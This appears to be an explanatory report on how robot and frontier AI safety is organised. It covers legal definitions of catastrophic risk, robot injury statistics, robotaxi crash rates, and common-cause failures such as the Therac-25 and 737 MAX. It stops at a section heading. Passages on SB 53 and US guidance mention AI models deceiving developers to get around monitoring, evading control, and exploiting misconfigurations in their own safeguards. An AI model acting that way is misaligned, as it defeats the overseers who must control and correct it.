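# How robotics and AI safety practice is organised to prevent large-scale accidents

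## What is a large-scale accident, and who is responsible for preventing one?

Robot safety and AI safety both aim to keep automated systems from harming people. Robot safety is a branch of machinery safety, an engineering discipline that developed around presses, saws and conveyors and expanded to include industrial robots when factories began installing them in the 1960s. Its practitioners write standards, calculate failure rates and fence off moving parts. AI safety practice deals with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and with AI agents, which are models with tools that let them take a series of actions by themselves. Developers, governments and outside researchers have developed most of its procedures since about 2023.

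A large-scale accident is a rare event in which a single cause harms dozens of people or more. Responsibility for preventing one is divided among firms, committees and authorities.

### Basic terms

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a pan of boiling water on a stove. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so the same pan is a greater risk when a toddler is in the kitchen. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, consolidated text, 2023) similarly defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health" and risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of such injury. The EU AI Act defines risk in almost the same way but refers to "harm" in general, which could include damage to property, infrastructure or rights.

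An incident is an unwanted event that causes harm or breaks a safety limit, such as a car running a red light. It becomes an accident if the car hits a cyclist and nobody meant it to. If the driver brakes hard and stops just short of the line, that is a near miss, because no incident occurred but one easily could have. Machinery law requires the European Commission to consider serious near misses, or "close calls", as well as accidents when it decides which types of machine need stricter checks.

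The word "accident" excludes deliberate attacks. In *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned software, Feng, Zhang and colleagues describe the traditional division, in which safety deals with random faults and unintended interactions and security deals with adversaries. They think this division is breaking down for these robots. For example, an attacker's laser and an accidental reflection can cause the same misreading in a distance sensor, and then the same collision.

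A safety function is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk, such as a microwave oven cutting its power when someone opens the door. Engineers grade how reliably such a function must work in performance levels from a to e. A safe state is a condition in which a machine no longer endangers anyone, such as a lawnmower with its engine off and its blade stopped. Most factory machines can easily reach a safe state, and the Machinery Regulation requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop. An aircraft in mid-flight has no comparable state. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is ending the running program, but this does not undo messages already sent or remove files already copied elsewhere.

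A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A teacher makes a small one when she writes down why a canoe trip is safe enough for her class: the lake is shallow, there is one instructor for every four children, the club tested the lifejackets in spring, and the trip will be cancelled if the wind exceeds a set speed. The argument applies only to that lake and that class, so she would need a new one for a different lake.

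### Three sizes of accident

In the smallest kind of accident, one machine hurts one or a few people near it, and stopping the machine ends the accident.

A larger kind of accident begins with one fault that many machines or sites share, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Robots that share software are exposed to this, so Feng and colleagues treat the update channels and cloud services that connect a fleet to shared models as a separate layer of the robot system.

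When robots share software, a single fault can make them all fail at once, so a large accident can become more likely even if the expected number of injuries stays the same. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 robots and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person in a given year. The expected number of injuries is 0.1 a year. If the robots fail independently, the chance of ten or more injuries in one year is below one in a quadrillion. If instead the whole risk comes from a fault in their shared software, so that either all of them fail or none does, the expected number is still 0.1 a year, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of 1,000 injuries. An engineer who assesses one robot at a time would get the same result in both cases.

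The largest accidents are catastrophes, which cause deaths or damage on the scale of a major disaster. There is no natural threshold between a bad common-cause failure and a catastrophe, so legislators have had to set one.

### Legal yardsticks

California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The figure of 50 was a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and the Assembly's September 2025 analysis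 gives the final figure.

The casualty count is not sufficient by itself. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

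The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and lawful activity of the federal government. It applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, so it would not cover a fault in ordinary factory software that killed 60 workers. It also seems to exclude a plain error by a frontier model. If a model miscalculated a drug dose for every hospital in a chain, the result would be neither murder nor assault, and the list leaves out negligent killing. The drafters were thinking more about weapons, crime and loss of control than about malfunction.

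SB 53 sets a lower threshold for the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. Loss of control of a frontier model counts if it injures even one person. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The EU AI Act has two terms, and neither corresponds to California's. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* reproduces the definitions as amended in July 2026. A "serious incident" can be quite small. One death qualifies if an AI system's malfunction led to it, even indirectly. So does serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. "Systemic risk" is the large-scale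 term, and it has no numerical threshold. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, through their reach or through their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The risks must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from one model into the many products built on it. This last condition is close to what engineers call a common-cause failure. The open wording lets a regulator act on harms that nobody listed in advance, but it also means that a developer cannot calculate which risks qualify.

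US federal guidance sets no minimum level of harm for an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence" (SI), the term US agencies have used for AI in official documents since autumn 2026. The term implies no particular level of ability. The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator imposed. Unauthorised payments or movements of physical equipment can qualify, even if they affect no one outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the guidance treats the action as instructed and the attack as the primary cause.

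### The chain of responsibility

The roles around a factory robot have had decades to settle. Some have a clear counterpart for AI models and others hardly any.

| Role | With a factory robot | With a frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Component maker | Supplies sensors, brakes and controllers, with data on how often they fail | Supplies chips and computing time, usually with no safety duty for the model |
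| Robot maker or AI developer | Designs the arm and its control system | Trains and tests the model and decides on release |
| Integrator | Combines the arm with tools, fences, sensors and a task | Builds the model into a product |
| Employer or operator | Trains staff and maintains the safeguards | Decides what data and systems an agent may reach |
| Standards committee | Agrees on tests and reliability targets | Has issued general AI standards; developers' own policies fill much of the rest |
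| Certifier or auditor | Grants or refuses a certificate where the law demands one | Tests the model and reports, but issues no licence to release it |
| Regulator | Inspects products and workplaces | Receives reports and enforces duties |
| Accident investigator | Often a labour inspectorate | Mostly the developer, at times with outside researchers |
| Insurer | Prices the risk and can insist on safeguards | Does the same with very little claims history |
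| Court | Settles compensation and guilt after harm | Does the same, with few precedents |

One firm can hold several roles. For example, a company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as the manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. Learned software calls the division between these roles into question. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), an account of an engineering panel on AI in vehicles and robots, reports that regulators, insurers and corporate buyers increasingly ask who remains accountable when a machine makes the decision.

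### A robot and a model, from design to use

For example, the EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 to a welding robot made for a car-parts plant in the EU. During design, the maker's own engineers and managers can stop the project. The version of the regulation on EUR-Lex requires them to define the machine's limits, allow for foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, estimate the risks, and then remove the hazards or reduce the risks. Some parts also need outside approval. If the sensor that detects people uses machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, it must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU country. The notified body must withhold the certificate if the sensor does not meet the requirements.

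A robot arm usually leaves the factory as "partly completed machinery", because without a tool and a task it cannot do any specific job. The integrator adds the welding gun, the fence, the sensors and the program, and so becomes the manufacturer of the finished installation. The integrator can keep the robot from entering service by refusing to sign the declaration of conformity, which no outsider countersigns for most robot installations.

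Once the robot is in use, the employer can take it out of service, and a worker can stop it from the workstation, where the stop control must override the start control. A labour inspector can close a dangerous workplace. If the design is at fault, the manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall the product. A national market surveillance authority can order a recall or ban sales. It can demand action even when a machine meets every requirement but still presents a risk. These enforcement powers have applied since July 2023 to machines sold under the older Machinery Directive.

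A frontier AI model has to pass fewer checks. While a company trains and tests one, in practice only that company has both the knowledge and the means to stop. Article 2 of the EU AI Act, as given in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework, which is a policy on dangerous capabilities, tests, safeguards and release decisions, but they don't need anyone's permission to train a model. The federal guidance, which is voluntary, recommends mechanisms that can rapidly block or terminate an agent.

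The developer also decides whether to release a model. Outside evaluators can warn against release but cannot veto it. After release, a business customer can cut off an agent's access to the customer's systems, and the European Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. The developer can switch the model off for everyone if it runs on the developer's servers. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone may have a copy, and no recall can remove every copy.

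On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from that model and the more advanced Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both for every user. According to Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?*, this was the first use of export controls on an AI model itself rather than on hardware such as chips. Most of what is publicly known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic and unnamed sources. In a statement quoted in The Tech Portal's *US Govt asks Anthropic to cut access for its latest Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way round the model's safeguards, and it disagreed that this justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, according to Park's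 *Claude Fable 5 Is Back After US Lifts Export Controls* (2026).

An EU authority that bans a machine must give the other member states details of the risk and the manufacturer's counter-arguments, and those states then have three months to object. The order against Fable 5 made the product unavailable worldwide within days of its launch, and if Anthropic's account is right, the company was given no written evidence to respond to.

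### Two traditions of safety work

This difference in procedure comes partly from the fields' ages and otherwise from what each field knows before it starts. Feng and colleagues trace the older tradition to standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 10218, for industrial robots. Its core method is to analyse the hazards and then assign each safety function a required level of reliability. An engineer who looks at a welding cell can list nearly every way it might hurt someone: crushing, impact, burns, electric shock and glare from the arc. The engineer then has to work out how often the safeguards will fail and set a limit on that rate.

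A developer of frontier models cannot list a model's abilities at the outset, because training can produce abilities that nobody specified and that the developer has to discover by testing. Frontier safety frameworks therefore rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. The federal guidance also advises companies to design their controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Machine designers allow for careless or inventive people, but they have not usually had to allow for a machine that finds gaps in its own safeguards. Developers cannot safely assume that a failure rate from one round of tests will hold for the next model, because its abilities may differ.

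Robots that run on learned models belong to both traditions. The panel described by Li and colleagues concluded that nobody can list every scenario for such machines in advance, and its safety engineers wanted to extend hazard analysis to cover them rather than discard it. The Machinery Regulation already forbids machines with self-evolving behaviour from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space". This rule is close to the American definition of a control incident, which also depends on whether a system leaves the scope its operator set. A fence or a limit switch can keep a robot arm inside its space, and engineers can estimate how often it will fail. Developers do not yet have a barrier with a comparable failure estimate for an AI agent with network access.

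## How often do robots injure and kill people today?

As far as the records show, robots rarely kill people at work. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) relies on a count by its researcher Larry Layne. Layne's paper, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), found 41 deaths in 26 years, or one or two a year. Injuries are far more common, and most known accidents hurt one or a few people beside a single machine. It is harder to say whether robots are more dangerous than other machines or human drivers, because most records count accidents but not the number of robots, hours of use or miles driven.

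### The first deaths

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, 25, climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand when the automated inventory system had a fault. The arm of a still-running one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. Posch (2026) writes in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that half an hour passed before anyone found his body. According to Layne, the robot kept working during that time.

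Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, died in 1981 when the arm of a robot he had come to repair crushed him. Unhooking the fence around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada climbed over the fence and accidentally activated the robot. His colleagues did not know that opening the fence would switch it off.

The best-documented early death happened at a die-casting plant in Michigan in July 1984. A robot there took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and fed them to a press, in a cycle of about a minute. A 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience got past the safety rail while the robot was running, probably to clear scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole, and he died five days later.

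The pole was a safeguard meant to stop the arm from swinging too far. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), who investigated the death for NIOSH, pointed out in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* that the pole had created the gap in which the operator died. They also found that the rail had openings of 19 and 32 inches, wide enough to walk through. The robot stalled against the operator's chest but kept pushing because it had not completed its programmed movement. His co-workers could not free him with the robot's hand-held controller, and the director of manufacturing finally did so with a controller from another robot.

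*Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), a bulletin from NIOSH's parent agency, the CDC, called the 1984 death the first documented robot-related death in the United States, although Williams had died in the same state five years earlier. NIOSH had learned of the 1984 case from a county coroner, through a voluntary scheme for reporting product-related deaths, so it could easily miss a death that no coroner reported.

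Sanderson and his colleagues compared the case with four deaths in Japan and listed the common features. The victims were experienced workers who entered a live robot's area to fix a problem. They had bypassed a safeguard or broken a rule, sometimes without meaning to, and the robot struck them from behind and pushed them against other equipment. Williams's death fits most of this description, except that his job required him to be in the rack.

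A mobile robot killed a worker in much the same way in 2015. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues) describes a driverless forklift at a water-bottling company in Washington State that stopped and sounded an alarm when its sensors detected an obstacle. Investigators think the worker bent under the raised forks to pull away a piece of plastic without first pressing the emergency stop. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted automatically and the forks came down on him.

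### Forty-one deaths or sixty-one

Layne used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. The census has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its short written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", and read each match to confirm that a robot had played a part in the death. He included a fatal fall during work on a robot, for example, but excluded cases where the description mentioned robots only as part of the victim's usual job.

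Of the 41 deaths he confirmed:

- 34 (83%) involved a stationary robot;
- 32 (78%) involved a robot that struck the worker while moving under its own power;
- 24 (59%) happened during maintenance.

The census describes the task for 17 of the maintenance deaths. In 12 of those, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These small jobs interrupt production, so workers have a reason to do them without shutting the machine down.

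The shares for robot contact and maintenance are minimums, because many descriptions are too brief to mention either. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases from the first 13 years and 73% of those from the next 13. Layne thinks fuller descriptions may explain the difference. He also believes his search missed some deaths because it left out terms such as "manipulator".

NIOSH (2017) had announced a higher figure of 61 robot-related deaths for 1992–2015. Layne's study covers those years and two more. If both counts drew on the same kind of record, his omits at least 20 of the 61 cases.

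NIOSH has not explained the change. The 2017 announcement gave no method, and Layne's paper does not mention the earlier number. The most likely reason is that the first count used a looser definition of a robot or checked keyword matches less strictly. NIOSH's current overview, *Robotics in the Workplace*, gives only the figure of 41. Because a recount by the same institute removed a third of the cases, a rise or fall of one or two deaths a year is not evidence of a trend.

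### Injuries that people survive

US employers overseen by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must report work injuries that lead to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015–2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mostly to legs and feet. The accidents averaged 1.2 injuries each, far below the scale that legislators have in mind when they write about catastrophic risk.

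Robot accidents are also a tiny part of all severe work injuries. OSHA's *2024 Severe Injury Report Statistics* lists 9,034 reports for that year, while the earlier study found fewer than ten robot accidents in an average year, or about one for every thousand reports. However, federal OSHA covers only about half of US workers, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026), so the reports leave out much of the country. Michigan, where six of the 41 deaths Layne identified occurred, runs its own inspectorate outside the federal system.

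Compensation claims include milder injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 confirmed robot-related claims from Ohio's state insurance fund. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work. Six claims were for permanent total disability and one was for a death. The study counted injuries broadly, including 222 claims for overexertion and similar strains, such as a back injury from lifting robot parts, and 202 claims in which the robot had no power at the time.

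The number of claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for many firms. The fund does not cover most very large employers, which insure themselves. Even if robots became no safer, claims would fall if robot work moved into those employers' plants or if the insured factories employed fewer people.

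Problems with surgical robots are recorded separately, in reports collected by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed the reports for 2000–2013 and found 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. It estimates a rate of about 83 deaths and injuries per 100,000 operations, which changed little over the period. These figures are more than a decade old, and a report to the FDA does not establish that the robot caused the harm. Judging the robots' safety would also require the rate of deaths and injuries for the same procedures done without them.

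All of these counts leave out the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites evidence that work injuries, accidents or compensation claims fell as firms adopted robots in the United States, Germany, Italy and South Korea. But in Norway, Umblijs and Østbakken (2025) found more doctor-certified sick leave, with muscle and joint complaints concentrated among workers in routine manual jobs. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because sick leave may capture gradual strain that accident statistics miss.

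### Why a count needs a denominator

The 41 deaths are spread almost evenly over the period, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017, according to Layne. If US factories followed a roughly similar trend, the number of deaths per robot fell sharply.

A rough calculation suggests that there were fewer deaths per robot in the US in 2013–2017 than in 1984, although there were more known deaths per year. CDC estimated that US workplaces had 6,200 industrial robots in 1982. If there were about as many in 1984, the one known death that year gives a rate of 16 per 100,000 robots. Layne found nine deaths for 2013–2017, or 1.8 a year. That would equal the 1984 rate only if the country had about 11,000 robots, and it had many times that number.

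The rate for 1984 is unreliable because it is based on a single death, and the year was chosen because that death occurred. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a study of the jobs that roboticists hope to automate, uses elephant trainers to illustrate this problem. So few people do this work that a few deaths make it look extremely dangerous, while in most years nobody dies and it ranks among the safest occupations. The study also notes that, by some estimates, administrative databases miss up to 70% of work injuries, so accident counts can be as unreliable as robot counts.

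A rate per robot also averages over workers who never go near one. Most of the known deaths involved maintenance. A plant manager would therefore learn more from deaths per hour spent inside a robot's guarded area, but none of these records includes those hours.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Driverless taxis are better documented because Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, publishes its mileage. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, released an independent comparison with human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the researchers started with 736 crashes involving automated driving systems on public roads from 2021 through 2024. They removed duplicates and events that were not real collisions, then estimated which of the rest would have been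 reported to the police if a human had been driving.

The crashes had to be filtered because human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police, whereas robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped underside. Only 22% of the 736 crashes passed the filter. Waymo accounted for 89 of these, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles during the study period, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities, which implies roughly 900,000 crashes over the 222 billion miles they drove. The totals can't be compared directly because the distances differ so much, but the rates show that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile.

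The study could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors Cruise and Zoox because neither company had supplied its mileage. It attributed 50 crashes to Cruise and 10 to Zoox. If Cruise's cars had driven 5 million miles, their rate would be 10 crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate. If they had driven 50 million miles, it would be one per million, lower than Waymo's.

Two other comparisons use different measures. Waymo's own figures run through June 2026 and mainly cover severe crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study by Di Lillo and colleagues that compares liability claims.

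| Who compared | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Waymo's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, as reported by ConsumerAffairs | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same four cities | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | About 271 million | An average human driver over the same distance in its cities | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death; 82% fewer with an airbag deployment |
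| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for the overall driving population | 88% fewer property-damage claims; 92% fewer bodily-injury claims |

An insurers' institute, claims data and Waymo's own analysis agree, so the result is hard to dismiss as publicity, though all three depend on Waymo's mileage. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes instead of about 58. The exact percentage could easily shift with numbers this small, but even twice as many serious crashes would leave a reduction of about 90%. A comparison of deaths alone would rest on even fewer cases.

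Waymo's results in the IIHS study also varied by city. Its crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the institute considered that sample too small to be reliable. A company's average crash rate may therefore not hold when it expands into harder cities.

These rates count every crash involving a robotaxi, whoever caused it. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes the one death in federal reports of Waymo collisions between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. Other companies' automated cars have harmed people more directly. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged one in San Francisco in 2023. Waymo's results are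 not evidence of how safe other companies' cars are.

An accident rate can also mislead when its denominator does not match the accidents counted. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 automated-vehicle incidents per million miles, close to its figure of 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The paper warns that the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses and software anomalies, while the miles are from California alone.

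### Humanoid robots

Humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, have little accident record yet. In 2026 one danced out of control in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Makers told the Wall Street Journal (republished by Mint) that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids. The newspaper did not report how many machines or working hours this covered, and it described humanoids as just starting to enter factories and warehouses.

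If the world's humanoids had worked a total of 1,000 robot-years without seriously injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as 3 serious injuries per 1,000 robot-years, at 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 humanoids would cause 300 serious injuries a year.

The makers' statement would be weak evidence even if the number of hours were known. Agility, an Oregon company, has humanoids working in an auto-parts factory, but inside a Plexiglas cage. Hours worked behind a barrier are of little use for predicting what will happen when people work within reach of humanoids, some of which now weigh nearly 200 pounds and could fall and crush someone.

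## How can one fault in an automated system harm many people?

Most robot accidents harm only people beside one machine, but a single fault can reach many more people in several ways:

- A manufacturer copies a design error into every unit it sells.
- A software update carries an error to a whole fleet.
- Many machines depend on the same server, network or power supply, and it fails.
- An intruder takes over one machine and uses it to reach others.
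- Automation controls an aircraft or a plant, where one failure can endanger hundreds of people.

Engineers add backups to protect against such faults, and much then depends on whether one cause can disable the backups too.

### Why a second safeguard may add little

Suppose a robot cell has a light curtain, which stops the robot when someone crosses a beam, and a pressure-sensitive mat, which stops it when someone steps on the floor inside. Each fails once in every 1,000 times someone walks in. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together once in a million entries (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

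However, the curtain and the mat may share a power supply or a relay, or the same technician may have wired both wrongly. Engineers often describe this with a "beta factor", β, which is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause that disables both. If each safeguard fails with probability p, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each member of the pair fails once in 1,000 demands (p = 0.001) and 5% of those failures come from shared causes (β = 5%), shared causes produce 50 joint failures per million demands and coincidence produces 0.9. The total is about 51 per million, so this modest overlap makes the pair fail about 50 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

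A third safeguard exposed to the same causes would reduce the total only from 51 to 50 in a million, while halving β would reduce it to about 26. An engineer therefore gains more from separate power supplies and different types of sensor than from another copy of the same device. The method's weak point is the estimate of β. Engineers usually base it on checklists and sparse failure data, and they cannot include a shared cause that nobody has thought of.

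### The Therac-25: one design in eleven machines

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three died from the effects. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no authority officially investigated the accidents. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits and regulators' files.

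The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable had to move into place. If the strong beam fired while the turntable was in the wrong position, it hit the patient directly.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL chose not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. A single programmer had written that software over several years, partly from code begun in 1972 for an older machine. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number. The analysis covered computer hardware failures but excluded any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that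 software does not wear out.

The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said that was impossible. AECL's engineers told the hospital's physicist much the same. In July the machine overdosed a patient in Hamilton, Ontario. AECL blamed a small switch, modified it and told users that the machine was now safer. After a third overdose, in Yakima, Washington, the company wrote in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused it and that there had been no other incidents.

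The next overdose happened in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. AECL again said that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem at the hospital. Nobody could find one, so the clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April, and it overdosed another patient four days later.

This time the hospital's physicist and the operator worked out how to reproduce the fault. The operator had typed "X" for X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "E" for electrons. The machine's magnets took about eight seconds to adjust. If the operator finished the correction within that time, one part of the software registered it and another did not, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. A slow typist would never have triggered the fault, which helps explain why AECL's testing missed it. The first Tyler patient was prescribed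 180 rads, and later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine displayed only "Malfunction 54", and the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), an article by a medical physicist, lists the machine's failure to shut itself down permanently as one cause of the deaths.

As a first remedy, AECL told clinics to remove the cap of the cursor key and tape over the contacts. The FDA rejected this as inadequate and declared the machine defective in May 1986, but clinics went on using it while AECL revised its plans. In January 1987 a different software error caused another overdose in Yakima. A counter that could only hold values up to 255 regularly returned to zero, and each time it did, the software skipped a check of the turntable's position. The American and Canadian regulators then told clinics to stop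 routine treatment, and AECL added hardware safeguards.

All 11 machines contained these errors, which were present throughout many years of uneventful operation. The Therac-20 had the same error that caused the Tyler deaths, but its interlocks prevented any injuries, so nobody noticed the error until after the accidents. The software's good record came from hardware that the new machine no longer had. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety depends on the whole system, and that reusing a proven program does not make a new system safe. Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* (2017) that designers of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants still often replaced hardware backups with software.

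### The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and 346 deaths

Each Therac-25 could injure only the patient on its table, but the same kind of error on an airliner can kill everyone on board. Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. The crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 killed 157.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Originally, MCAS acted only when the aircraft was at a high angle to the oncoming air and was also turning or pulling up hard, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. When Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, it removed the requirement that the aircraft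 be turning or pulling up hard and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing's hazard analysis rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it. That grade allows a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and lets the design depend on a single sensor. The highest grade, "catastrophic", allows one failure in a billion hours and forbids any design in which a single failure can cause the disaster.

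Boeing assumed that pilots could counter an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving only the tail. It had not simulated a failed sensor, which also sets off a stall warning and makes the two pilots' instruments disagree. The analysis in effect treated the pilots as an independent safeguard, even though the fault that activated MCAS also gave them false alarms. A reliability calculation that treats a machine and its human backup as independent will miss this kind of common-cause failure.

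Certification did not correct the error. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its checking to employees of the manufacturer, in this case Boeing. They know the design, but they are under pressure from their employer's schedule and costs. According to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual when the officials involved did not know how powerful the system had become.

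Indonesia's accident investigators traced the Lion Air crash step by step in their 2019 report:

1. Mechanics fitted a second-hand sensor that read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it.
2. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew switched off the electric control of the tail and landed safely, but left this out of their report to the mechanics.
3. The aircraft took off again the next morning with the same sensor. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, and each time it could act again five seconds later.
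4. He handed over to the first officer, who countered it less firmly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off.

After this crash, the FAA told pilots how to switch off the electric tail control. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, unless the aircraft was fixed, the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On the Ethiopian flight, a sensor failed just after take-off. The crew switched off the electric control, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand wheel. They switched the electric control back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and they could not recover.

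Regulators worldwide then grounded the fleet, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

### Updates that reach every machine

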